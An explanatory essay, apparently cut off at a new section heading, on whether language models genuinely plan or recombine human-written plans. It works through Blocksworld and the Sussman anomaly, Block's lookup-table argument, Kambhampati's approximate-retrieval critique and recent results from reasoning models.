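# Have language models learned to plan, or do they echo human plans?

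## What is planning, and how can a plan be written without it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on vast collections of human writing, which include many plans, such as recipes, travel itineraries, construction schedules and worked solutions to puzzles. When asked how to get three parcels to three cities with two trucks, a model will return a numbered list of steps, which is often correct. Some researchers hold that the models have learned to plan through training. Others hold that the models recombine plans that people wrote, so any thinking reflected in the steps was done by those people.

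Early language models mostly wrote bad plans. More recently, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave 360 newly created problems to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and to two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning software. Gemini solved 245, and the better of the two winners solved 234. This result doesn't settle whether language models plan or echo human plans, because several quite different processes can produce a correct plan. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary from automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds planning programs.

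### States, actions and valid plans

In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) informally describe planning as choosing and arranging actions for a purpose, which they say depends on predicting what each action will do in each situation. In their textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting*, they pose two questions for anyone who deliberates: what will happen if I do this, and which actions would bring about the effect I want? Planning requires an answer to both. It means working out which actions would reach a goal, using what those actions require and what they change. Echoing, the rival explanation for a model's plans, means producing plan text by recalling or adapting plans from the training text, without working out whether the actions fit the situation.

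The formal version is simple. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which come in two kinds: facts the action makes true and facts it makes false. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end. Write s for a state and pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the preconditions, additions and deletions of an action a. The action is legal in s when every fact in pre(a) belongs to s, and performing it leads to the new state

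s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a given starting state to a goal. It is valid if every action is legal when its turn comes and the last state contains all the goal facts. So a plan can fail by containing an impossible step, or by running smoothly to the wrong place. An optimal plan is a valid plan that no other valid plan beats on cost, which usually means the number of actions.

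Researchers write all this down in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file holds the domain, which is the set of rules for actions. For example, trucks can drive between connected cities, and packages can go on and off trucks. A second file holds one instance of the domain, with its objects, starting state and goal. For example, a truck and a package start in Paris, and the goal is to get the package to London.

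A classical planner is a program that reads the two files and searches through the states that the actions can reach until it finds one that satisfies the goal. Ghallab and colleagues describe classical planning as path-finding in a huge network of states. A validator has the much easier job of executing a finished plan step by step and reporting whether it is valid. Language models are not guaranteed to produce valid plans, or to find a plan when one exists, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every model-written plan through a standard validator called VAL and discarded the failures. VAL's verdict depends only on the plan and the problem, not on how the plan was produced.

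### How language models get their abilities

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write fluent text. This procedure does not reward a plan for being valid, so it favors a faulty plan that thousands of people have copied over a correct one that nobody has written.

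Fine-tuning continues a model's training by imitation, but on a narrower, chosen set of examples. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,000 small planning problems and their solutions. The model then solved 122 of 600 new problems.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of examples. The system acts and receives a reward that depends on the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward over time. If the reward comes from a validator, the system can in principle arrive at plans that appear nowhere in the training text, because the reward depends on whether a plan succeeds, regardless of whether it resembles that text.

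Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 tokens on some problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 problems and its GPT-5 solved 205. The researchers think this improvement is likely due to GPT-5's training on problems that call for reasoning.

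### Three blocks

The standard toy domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand restacks blocks on a table, one at a time, into a required arrangement. Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance but has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. They worked on it for years because they thought that problems clean enough to prove things about teach us why planning is hard. Blocksworld has four actions. The rules below combine the definitions in Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* with the plain-English version in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022). A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

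| Action | Legal when | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |
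| Stack x on y | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear |

Now suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, A is on the table, and B is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman. It was in print by 1975 (Tate, 1975), and *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) credits Allen Brown with the problem and Sussman with making it famous.

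The goal has two parts, and achieving them one at a time means undoing the first to reach the second, whichever comes first. Starting with "A on B" means unstacking C from A, putting C down, and stacking A on B. But "B on C" then requires moving B, which has A on top of it, so A has to come off again. Starting with "B on C" takes only two actions, since B and C are both clear, and the result is a tower with B on C on A. A has to end up on top, but it can't be moved until B comes off C.

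Someone who takes "A on B" first and presses on regardless does get there, in ten actions: four to put A on B, two to take it off again, and four to build the tower properly. Tate noted this habit in STRIPS, one of the earliest planning programs, which often produced longer solutions than necessary when it had to repeat its attempts at a goal. Lecture notes from Cardiff University, *Blocks World*, start from the ten-action version and cancel the four steps that undo each other (pick up A, stack A on B, unstack A from B, put down A). Six remain:

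| Step | Action | Why it is legal | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | hand holds C | all three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | hand holds B, C is clear | B on C, A on the table |
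| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | hand holds A, B is clear | A on B on C |

No shorter plan exists. None of the three blocks starts in its final place, so each must move at least once, and each move takes two actions. The plan also has to alternate between the two parts of the goal. Steps 1 and 2 work toward "A on B", steps 3 and 4 toward "B on C", and steps 5 and 6 toward "A on B" again. Finding this order seems to require some thought about what each action will make impossible later.

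### Four ways to produce the six steps

Solving the Sussman anomaly seems to require planning, but a system could also have read the answer. The problem has been in textbooks and lecture notes for half a century, usually with the blocks labelled A, B and C and the solution printed underneath. A model that has stored such a passage can answer correctly by reproducing it word for word, but this method fails on any instance that nobody has written out.

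A system can also adapt a plan it remembers. Suppose it has stored the solution to an easier problem, in which all three blocks start on the table and the goal is the same tower: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. This plan reads as sensibly as a good one, but in the present problem it fails at the third action, because A has two blocks on top of it by then and can't be picked up. The repair is to add "unstack C, put down C" at the front. The system might check what "pick up A" requires, find that C blocks it, and clear C away. That is planning by the definition above, even though the system began from memory, and Ghallab and colleagues also count repairing a plan as planning. Or the system might be echoing, adding the two actions only because plans in its training text often open like that. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that language models mostly do something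 like this, rebuilding likely text from training patterns, and calls it approximate retrieval.

A learned policy maps the current situation and the goal to the next action, without searching or storing any plans. Given C on A and the tower as the goal, it outputs "unstack C". Given the new situation, it outputs "put down C". It never represents step 6 while choosing step 1. A good policy has learned from examples or rewards what tends to work in similar situations, much as an experienced driver has learned when to change gear.

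Search, finally, uses a world model, an internal representation that predicts what state an action will produce. In the starting state only two actions are legal, "unstack C from A" and "pick up B". The system predicts the state after each, finds the actions that are legal there, and repeats the process until a predicted state meets the goal. This is trivial for three blocks because there are only 22 possible states. The blocks can stand on the table in 13 arrangements (all separate, six ways of making a pair with one left over, six towers), and there are nine more states with one block in the hand. A search that tries all shorter plans before longer ones will find the six-action plan only after ruling out every shorter one.

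Some neural networks are hard to classify as either policies or search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained one on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned purely from reward, without a model of the game or a built-in search procedure. It solved 99% of test levels, while a rival design with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%. The network also solved considerably more levels when it had extra computing steps before its first move, which would be odd if it merely mapped situations to actions.

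Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, then looked inside a network of the same design. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity at each square of the grid, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its own future moves. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. When the researchers altered this internal activity, the network's play changed to follow the altered route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified part of the mechanism in a similar network.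 Its connections encode how each push changes a box's position, which is a partial world model, and the network uses them to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Networks that researchers had built and described as policies had learned something close to search. These networks play one game and are not language models, but they show that we can't safely infer a system's process from its design or the name of its training method.

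### A procedure that solves every instance

You can solve every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. This requires no look-ahead and no choice between possible futures. Gupta and Nau point out that it always produces a valid plan if one exists, in time proportional to the size of the problem. For m blocks, the plan takes at most 2m moves, counting a lift and a placement as one move. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux describe programs that used more refined methods and handled ten thousand blocks in a second.

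On the Sussman anomaly, the procedure first puts every block on the table (unstack C, put down C), then builds from the bottom (pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B). This is exactly the six-action plan, which is optimal. Researchers value the problem for its interleaved goals, but the procedure solves it without using the goals until all the blocks are on the table. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether a model planned or followed the procedure.

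A different instance distinguishes them. Suppose the blocks start as a tower, with A on B and B on C, and the goal is to have A on the table and B on C. Unstacking A and putting it down achieves this in two actions. The procedure takes six. It unstacks A, puts it down, unstacks B, puts it down, picks B up again, and stacks it back on C. VAL would accept both plans, so only their length shows which one came from the procedure.

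This sign appears in real models' plans. In an example from *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam and colleagues, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. OpenAI's GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, moved red to the table, and then put orange on red. The shortest plan has four actions, but GPT-4 used six because it moved red, which was already clear. The two instructions produce exactly this plan. But the prompt also contained a worked example with the sequence unstack, put down, pick up, stack, and GPT-4 may have extended that pattern to fit this problem. One plan isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Corrêa and colleagues had more evidence because they could read Gemini's reasoning traces, which often explicitly describe the strategy of moving every block to the table and then building.

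Short plans are weaker evidence for search than they look. Gupta and Nau give a slightly cleverer procedure that leaves a block alone once it is in its final place and moves a block straight to that place whenever it can. On the tower problem it finds the two-action plan, still without search. Its plans are never more than twice the optimal length, but they aren't always the shortest, because of situations that Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. In the simplest deadlock, a block is above another now and must be above it again at the end, but has to be moved out of the way in between. When several deadlocks overlap, setting down the right block can resolve more than one at once, and the hard part is choosing the right blocks. Gupta and Nau prove that finding shortest plans in general is NP-hard, which means that no fast procedure for it exists unless one exists for a large family of other difficult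 problems. If a system kept finding shortest plans for big instances full of deadlocks, it would be hard to explain its success by a simple recipe.

### Block's machine

Good output does not establish what process produced it. Ned Block (1981) gave a classic philosophical argument for this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which discusses the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed replies from a person's. Block argued against a refined version of the idea behind the test, that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

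Block asks the reader to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is astronomical but finite. A huge team of programmers stores on tape all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine looks up the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. The judge replies, the machine looks up the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour. The machine will answer anything sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

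One objection is that this only redefines "intelligent", since we ordinarily judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block answers with a chess player named Jones, who takes on two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Once you know how Jones does it, you stop crediting him with intelligence, without changing what you mean by the word. His performance echoes someone else's intelligence, and Block says the same of his machine. Another objection is that if this machine's cleverness belongs to its programmers, so does any machine's. Block replies that programmers could give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, and what it then did would be its own achievement. He objects to crediting a machine with answers that somebody worked out in advance, one by one.

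Block's machine would also be too large to build. He roughly estimates that an hour of talk allows 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but the objection matters more than he allows when judging real systems, as Blocksworld shows. With three blocks there are 13 × 13 = 169 combinations of a starting arrangement and a fully specified goal arrangement, few enough to write out by hand. With five blocks there are about 250,000, which a computer can easily store, and with ten there are about 3.5 million billion. The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks, and those of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477. Verbatim recall cannot explain success on the largest of these problems, but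 the two-instruction procedure can, and skilled adaptation might.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his diagnosis and locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Something like this is right for plans, at least in practice. A lookup table cannot produce a plan for an instance outside its list, so varied enough tests of behaviour can rule out some processes, even if no single correct plan can.

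### Does planning require search?

Suppose a language model runs something like the two-instruction procedure without mistakes. Researchers who agree on every fact about the model can still disagree about whether it is planning, because they mean different things by the word.

Some people think planning requires search. In their view, to plan is to consider possible futures and choose between them, which takes a world model and some way of comparing the results. Whoever first saw that clearing the table always works did some planning, but someone who follows that recipe afterwards doesn't have to. This is the older usage in reinforcement learning, and it is close to what Valmeekam and colleagues had in mind in 2023, when they attributed the power of language models to finding patterns rather than simulating a world, and blamed the models' bad plans partly on an inability to search through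 combinations of actions. Bush and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They require a system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence, but any method of prediction will do.

Others count any reliable and general method as planning. Guez and colleagues see no good reason to deny that a network is effectively planning if it has learned from examples to imitate a planning process almost perfectly. They judge a system's behaviour by whether it copes with new situations across a huge space of possibilities, learns from fairly little data, and does better with more computing time. A model that unstacks and rebuilds any set of blocks does well on the first criterion.

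Both views have awkward consequences. If planning requires search, a program that searches the 22 states of the three-block problem is planning, but a person who has learned to clear the table first is no longer planning when she stacks blocks, and neither is a program that handles ten thousand blocks in a second without searching. If reliability is enough, Block's table plans perfectly in any domain small enough to write down. The word "general" is meant to exclude the table, but it does so only if someone specifies how general a planner must be. The two-instruction procedure covers every possible arrangement of blocks but is useless for problems involving trucks.

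### Source, process and reach

Much of the quarrel over language models runs three questions together, and evidence can answer them separately.

One question is where the ability came from. It may have come from human plans in the model's training text, from later training on plans that a program generated, or from rewards for plans that worked. Researchers can investigate this by training models themselves on text whose contents they know, or by writing new problems that no training text could contain. Learning from human plans would not by itself make a model an echo, since apprentices also learn from other people's plans.

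Another question is how the model produces a plan, whether by recall, adaptation, a policy, search or some mixture. The useful evidence is the kind of mistake the model makes, whether its written reasoning affects its answer, and what researchers find when they read and alter its internal activity, as they did with the Sokoban networks. In some of that work, researchers look for latent planning in language models, in which an unwritten representation of a later word shapes the words leading up to it.

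The last is how far the ability extends, whether to more blocks, longer plans, domains with unfamiliar rules, or obfuscated versions of familiar problems. Testers obfuscate a problem by replacing words like "block" and "stack" with misleading or random ones while leaving its structure unchanged.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The Sokoban networks learned from reward alone, with no human solutions to copy, and do something like search, yet they can play only Sokoban. A program that unstacks all the blocks and rebuilds uses a method that came entirely from its programmer and does no search, yet it solves every Blocksworld problem. A language model could have learned everything it knows about planning from human examples, use that knowledge to search, and still fail whenever it faces rules it has never read about.

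## Why might training on human text yield only echoes?

The argument that language models can only echo begins with how developers make them. It has four premises:

1. Developers train language models to continue text that people wrote.
2. Such training yields approximate retrieval: the model rebuilds likely text from patterns and works nothing out.
3. Planning is computationally hard, while a model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so the model can't be doing the work that planning takes.
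4. Published plans show the finished steps and omit the search that found them, so the model never sees how anyone found a plan.

Most of the argument comes from Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University and began testing GPT-3 on planning problems in 2022. Nobody disputes that models start out by learning to continue text, but it is questionable to infer from this that they retrieve plans rather than make them.

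### What prediction requires

A training objective defines success but leaves the method open. Suppose the training text contains many sums, such as 4,817 + 2,936 = 7,753. A model could lower its prediction error by storing the sums or by developing an internal way to add, which would also work on sums it hasn't seen. Training favors any change that reduces the error, so knowing that a model learned by prediction doesn't tell us which method it learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post, calls inferring the method from the objective a confusion of levels. The post argues that people are also predictors at the level of the objective, because they predict what they will sense next, and that AI systems are more than predictors at the same levels as people are.

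In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) claims that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A reader who sees only 8,633 must factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder. Likewise, the person who wrote down six steps for the Sussman anomaly may have tried several orders first, but a model predicting step 1 sees only the problem, so predicting a planner's text may require planning.

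In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky says he was answering people who thought that imitating human text could never make a system smarter than its authors. He does answer them with the example of the primes. But other commenters object that knowing the ideal result of a training objective is very little help in predicting what a system will actually learn. No model can factor the enormous numbers that protect encrypted messages, however many examples its training text contains. When a model can't work out the answer, training produces a guess that takes less computation. For plans, the objective rewards a model for working out the first step, but also for opening a plan the way similar plans open.

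Another commenter relays an objection from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, that being good at predicting human text doesn't guarantee that a model will write good text itself. Any token a model writes could be a mistake, and the model then continues from it as if a person had written it. A model annotating a chess game might write that White has lost a queen, when White hasn't, and go on to analyze a position that doesn't exist. An illegal step in a long plan would cause a similar problem. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently, it would complete a 200-step plan only 13% of the time. Yet Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps from GPT-5. To have an even chance of completing that one, a model would need to get about 99.96% of steps right. Mistakes evidently don't have to accumulate as fast as the objection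 supposes, although the 1,729-step plan was for operating a lift, where a simple routine of fetching passengers one at a time would work.

### Approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) contrasts language models with databases. A database returns stored records exactly, while a language model reconstructs a probable continuation word by word, combining pieces of its training text. It therefore can't guarantee that it will reproduce even an answer it has memorized. Kambhampati attributes both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements to this mixing.

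He also calls the models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, traditionally by counting what followed those words in its training text. He reckons GPT-3.5 is roughly a 3,001-gram model. But the comparison doesn't explain how a model continues text it has never seen. Counting works for short sequences because they recur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^14,000 possible sequences of 3,000 tokens, so practically every long prompt is new and has no counts to look up. A literal table would be as impossible to build as Block's machine. The model has to generalize from other texts, and how it does so is in dispute.

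Kambhampati divides planning into having the relevant knowledge (actions, their preconditions and effects, standard recipes, old plans) and assembling it into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. He grants that models are good at supplying the knowledge but doubts that they do the assembling. A model asked to plan a wedding will return a sensible list, but nobody notices when one step undoes another because people don't follow the list literally. He thinks many published claims of planning ability rest on tasks like this, in which the steps hardly interact or a person quietly resolves the conflicts.

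Correct answers alone wouldn't persuade Kambhampati that a language model has learned to plan. When interviewers first asked candidates why manhole covers are round, they may have learned something about the people answering. Now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions. Language models are trained on far more text than any candidate could study, so Kambhampati looks for ways to change a problem that would disrupt recall but leave the reasoning the same. For example, GPT-4's results collapsed when his group replaced the familiar words in Blocksworld problems.

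In the slides for his talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) reports another such test. His group used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes remarks between actions, on simulated household tasks such as putting an apple in a cabinet. A version of GPT-3.5 completed 54% of the tasks when the prompt contained solved examples of the same kind of task. The rate fell to 18% when some of the examples were of a different kind, and to about 5% when all of them were. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, a study of the same method, also attributes success mainly to the similarity between the examples and the task, and finds that the content of the remarks made little difference.

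This is good evidence that the models of 2023 and 2024 relied on retrieval. It doesn't establish a limit on what models can learn from prediction, because a later model can do better on the same tests, as Gemini 3.1 Pro has on problems with scrambled names. Kambhampati's reply to some of this improvement is that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems only converts planning into retrieval, much as practice turns a deliberate skill into a habit. His slides caricature the procedure as making a trillion Blocksworld problems, solving them with a classical planner, fine-tuning GPT-4 on the solutions, and publishing a paper when it guesses right.

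The trillion examples in the caricature would cover only about one in 3,500 of the possible ten-block problems. If a model trained on them solved most of the others, it would have learned something that applies to those too, and its "retrieval" would be hard to distinguish from a learned policy. Kambhampati would still not call an approximate shortcut reasoning unless the system could establish from first principles that the result was correct. How demanding that requirement is depends on what the system has to establish. Someone who checks the preconditions and effects of each action is planning, even if she couldn't prove that her method always works.

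### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the idea of echoing its most famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, although they were not writing about planning. They worried that researchers were wasting effort on getting models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 to beat tests of language understanding, and that readers would mistake the models' fluent text for the words of someone accountable for it. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training text contains only forms. People talk with intentions and some idea of what their listeners know, but a model has neither, so any meaning in its text comes from the reader. They define a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together linguistic forms it has observed, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

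Much of this could be true of a system that plans. A classical planner has no intention to communicate and no experience of trucks. It manipulates the symbols in a PDDL file according to the preconditions and effects in that file, and all of these are forms. So whether a model means anything by "unstack C" is a separate question from whether it worked out that C has to move.

Bender and colleagues also deny that a model's text rests on "any model of the world", which matters for planning because search needs a world model. But their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a much stronger reason to doubt that a model has communicative intent than to doubt that it could learn to predict what happens to a stack of blocks when someone lifts one off. Plenty of text describes people moving things, and a planning prompt explicitly states the rules.

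### Hard problems and fixed computation

Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) gives the standard result on the difficulty of planning. It proves that, for the formal kind of planning, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means the task is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that no fast general method exists for PSPACE-complete problems. Planning stays this hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

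Planning is difficult because a problem can have a huge number of possible states, and even its shortest solution can be very long. With n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2^n possible states, so 100 facts allow about 10^30. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest plan for 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves.

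In his slides, Kambhampati contrasts the difficulty of planning with the speed of language models. A model takes constant time per token, so it answers a trivial question no faster than an undecidable one, meaning one of a kind that no program can always settle. He concludes that a model only guesses, and that a problem's difficulty doesn't affect its ability to guess the answer. He is partly right, because if planning has no fast general method, a model that must say in its next token whether a plan exists can't be solving arbitrary planning problems.

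No other method can solve the hardest planning problems quickly either. Corrêa and colleagues gave each classical planner half an hour per problem, and the best one left 126 of the 360 unsolved, yet nobody concludes that classical planners can't plan. Worst-case hardness also limits people, who manage because most of the problems they meet are much easier than the worst case. Finding a valid plan in Blocksworld is easy, so Bylander's theorem doesn't prevent a model from working one out step by step.

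A model also doesn't have to answer at once. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the total computation grows with the length of the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a model's intermediate tokens as carriers of state, which let one process continue across otherwise separate computation cycles. On the Sussman anomaly, a model that writes down the arrangement of blocks after every action only has to work out one small change at a time.

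In an April 2024 talk, Kambhampati dismissed this remedy, saying that asking a model to "pause" changes nothing. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) treat extra work at the time of answering as one of the two ideas behind such models, and compare it to the way game-playing programs use search to improve on a quick first guess. They warn against using the length of a trace to measure a problem's difficulty, and longer traces don't make hard problems easy. Gemini ran out of tokens on some of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, and no practical number would be enough for the worst cases. But the premise requires that a model can use only a fixed amount of computation on a problem, and that limit no longer applies.

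### Plans without the search

Most published plans, like recipes, list the steps that worked and leave out the failed attempts. Developers have tried to supply what is missing. Kambhampati and colleagues list methods such as paying people to write out their derivations, recording the steps of search programs, and having language models write many attempts and keeping those that end in a correct answer. But ordinary text does include some working. Textbooks go through examples, chess players annotate their games, and programmers argue in public about approaches that failed. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that derivations in the original training data may be why models can write plausible working even before any special training.

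When a text leaves out the search that produced a result, the model gets no demonstration of how to search, but training still rewards it for predicting the result correctly, as with Yudkowsky's primes. How far can a system get if it is trained only on results?

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether a network could play chess well by learning only the results of search. The researchers took positions from ten million games that people had played online and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to score every legal move, which gave them about 15 billion scores. Stockfish calculates each score by searching through possible continuations, but the researchers kept only the score. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to predict it. To play, the network predicts a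 score for each legal move in the current position and chooses the move with the highest score. No part of the program tries out continuations. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

The network played chess better than almost everyone, using a fixed amount of computation per move and training on no examples of search. This counts against the argument that a predictor must play badly when the problem is hard and its training data lacks demonstrations. But the network learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching, at a twentieth of a second each, or about 24 years of engine time in total. It did not learn from human moves, and it remained weaker than Stockfish. Kambhampati could fairly say that the researchers had turned search into something like memory.

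The network is a clear example of a learned policy. It plays well in positions it has never seen, and most of the planning behind its moves came from its teacher. But "without search" describes what the researchers built, and a network can develop something like search that nobody built in, as the Sokoban networks did.

### Better than the teachers

A model trained to echo people can outperform them, at least in chess. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models to continue the transcripts of games between weak players, with no engine marking the good moves. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500.

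A model can outplay the people it learned from through a kind of voting. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A model that copies this mixture will find the best move 40% of the time. But researchers can make it favor its likeliest option more strongly by lowering a setting called temperature. If p(a) is the learned probability of a move a, then at temperature τ the model plays a with a probability proportional to p(a)^(1/τ). At τ = 1 it copies the mixture. At τ = 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. Because players blunder in different places, a model that plays the most popular move avoids most of their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a faithful copy can't outplay the best player it learned from, but a model at low temperature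 can.

Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of the players fall into a trap, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. A model can surpass the players it learns from only if their errors differ, and Zhang and colleagues think a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed to do so because those players' errors were too similar.

Playing better than the people it learned from therefore doesn't prove that a model plans. The voting model could improve by 500 points without considering a single future position. But voting helps only when many people have faced much the same situation and the right choice at each step is more common than any particular mistake. Nobody has faced the problem of rearranging a particular set of several hundred blocks, so a model that solves it must be applying something more general than the most popular move, though this could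 still be the simple rule of clearing the table first.

Kambhampati proposes a different limit. In April 2025 he wrote on social media that neither ordinary language models nor reasoning models can get beyond "humanity's knowledge closure", as the marketing trade site PPC Land reported. He thinks true discoveries require an agent that acts in the world and learns from the results. He may be right about science, but this limit matters little for planning. In logic, the closure of our knowledge includes everything that follows from it. If Kambhampati means the word this way, the closure already contains every valid plan for a fully described problem, because the rules and the starting state determine which plans are valid. Classical planners don't go beyond this closure either.

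### Kambhampati's position since reasoning models

In early 2024 Kambhampati wrote that he had found no compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan in the normal sense of the words. By 2025 he and his colleagues had conceded that reasoning models seemed to bring significant improvements on planning problems that had defeated earlier models. They attribute the improvement to verifiers, which check a model's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for example, trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning, using programs to check its final answers to many artificial problems. Kambhampati had long recommended attaching an external verifier to a language model to check its guesses. In his view, DeepSeek's training builds some of the verifier's signal into the model, which improves its guesses. He and his colleagues still described reasoning models as brittle, overconfident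 and poor at generalizing, and recommended using them to generate proposals for an external verifier to check.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that by July he placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. His working hypothesis is that they still perform approximate retrieval, and that the text they write before answering makes the right retrieval more likely, as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. He doesn't deny the results, and said "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

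He still holds that models retrieve plans, but he has given up much of his claim about their performance. The two claims used to support each other. In 2024 the best evidence for retrieval was that models failed where a planner would succeed, and each new success weakens that evidence.

His critics think the successes have settled, or nearly settled, the matter. Corrêa and colleagues write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", and would rather ask what to build with models that can plan. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that his company's model reasons as a human would. He dismissed well-known negative results from Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Bubeck has a stake in the answer, and OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind its mathematical proof. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI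 at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that the reasoning models work better. She still wants to know whether they reach the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise people can't know when to trust them.

Kambhampati and his critics now differ mainly over what models learn from training with verifiers. He thinks that most of the time they probably absorb enough examples of an algorithm's steps to imitate them, rather than learning the algorithm itself. He expects this imitation to fail beyond some length, which he calls the inference horizon. Newer models have extended the horizon, though unevenly. But a model that had learned the right algorithm and made an error once in every thousand steps would also fail on long enough problems, so the existence of a horizon doesn't show whether a model has learned the algorithm or is imitating its steps.

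## Do people also learn to plan from examples?

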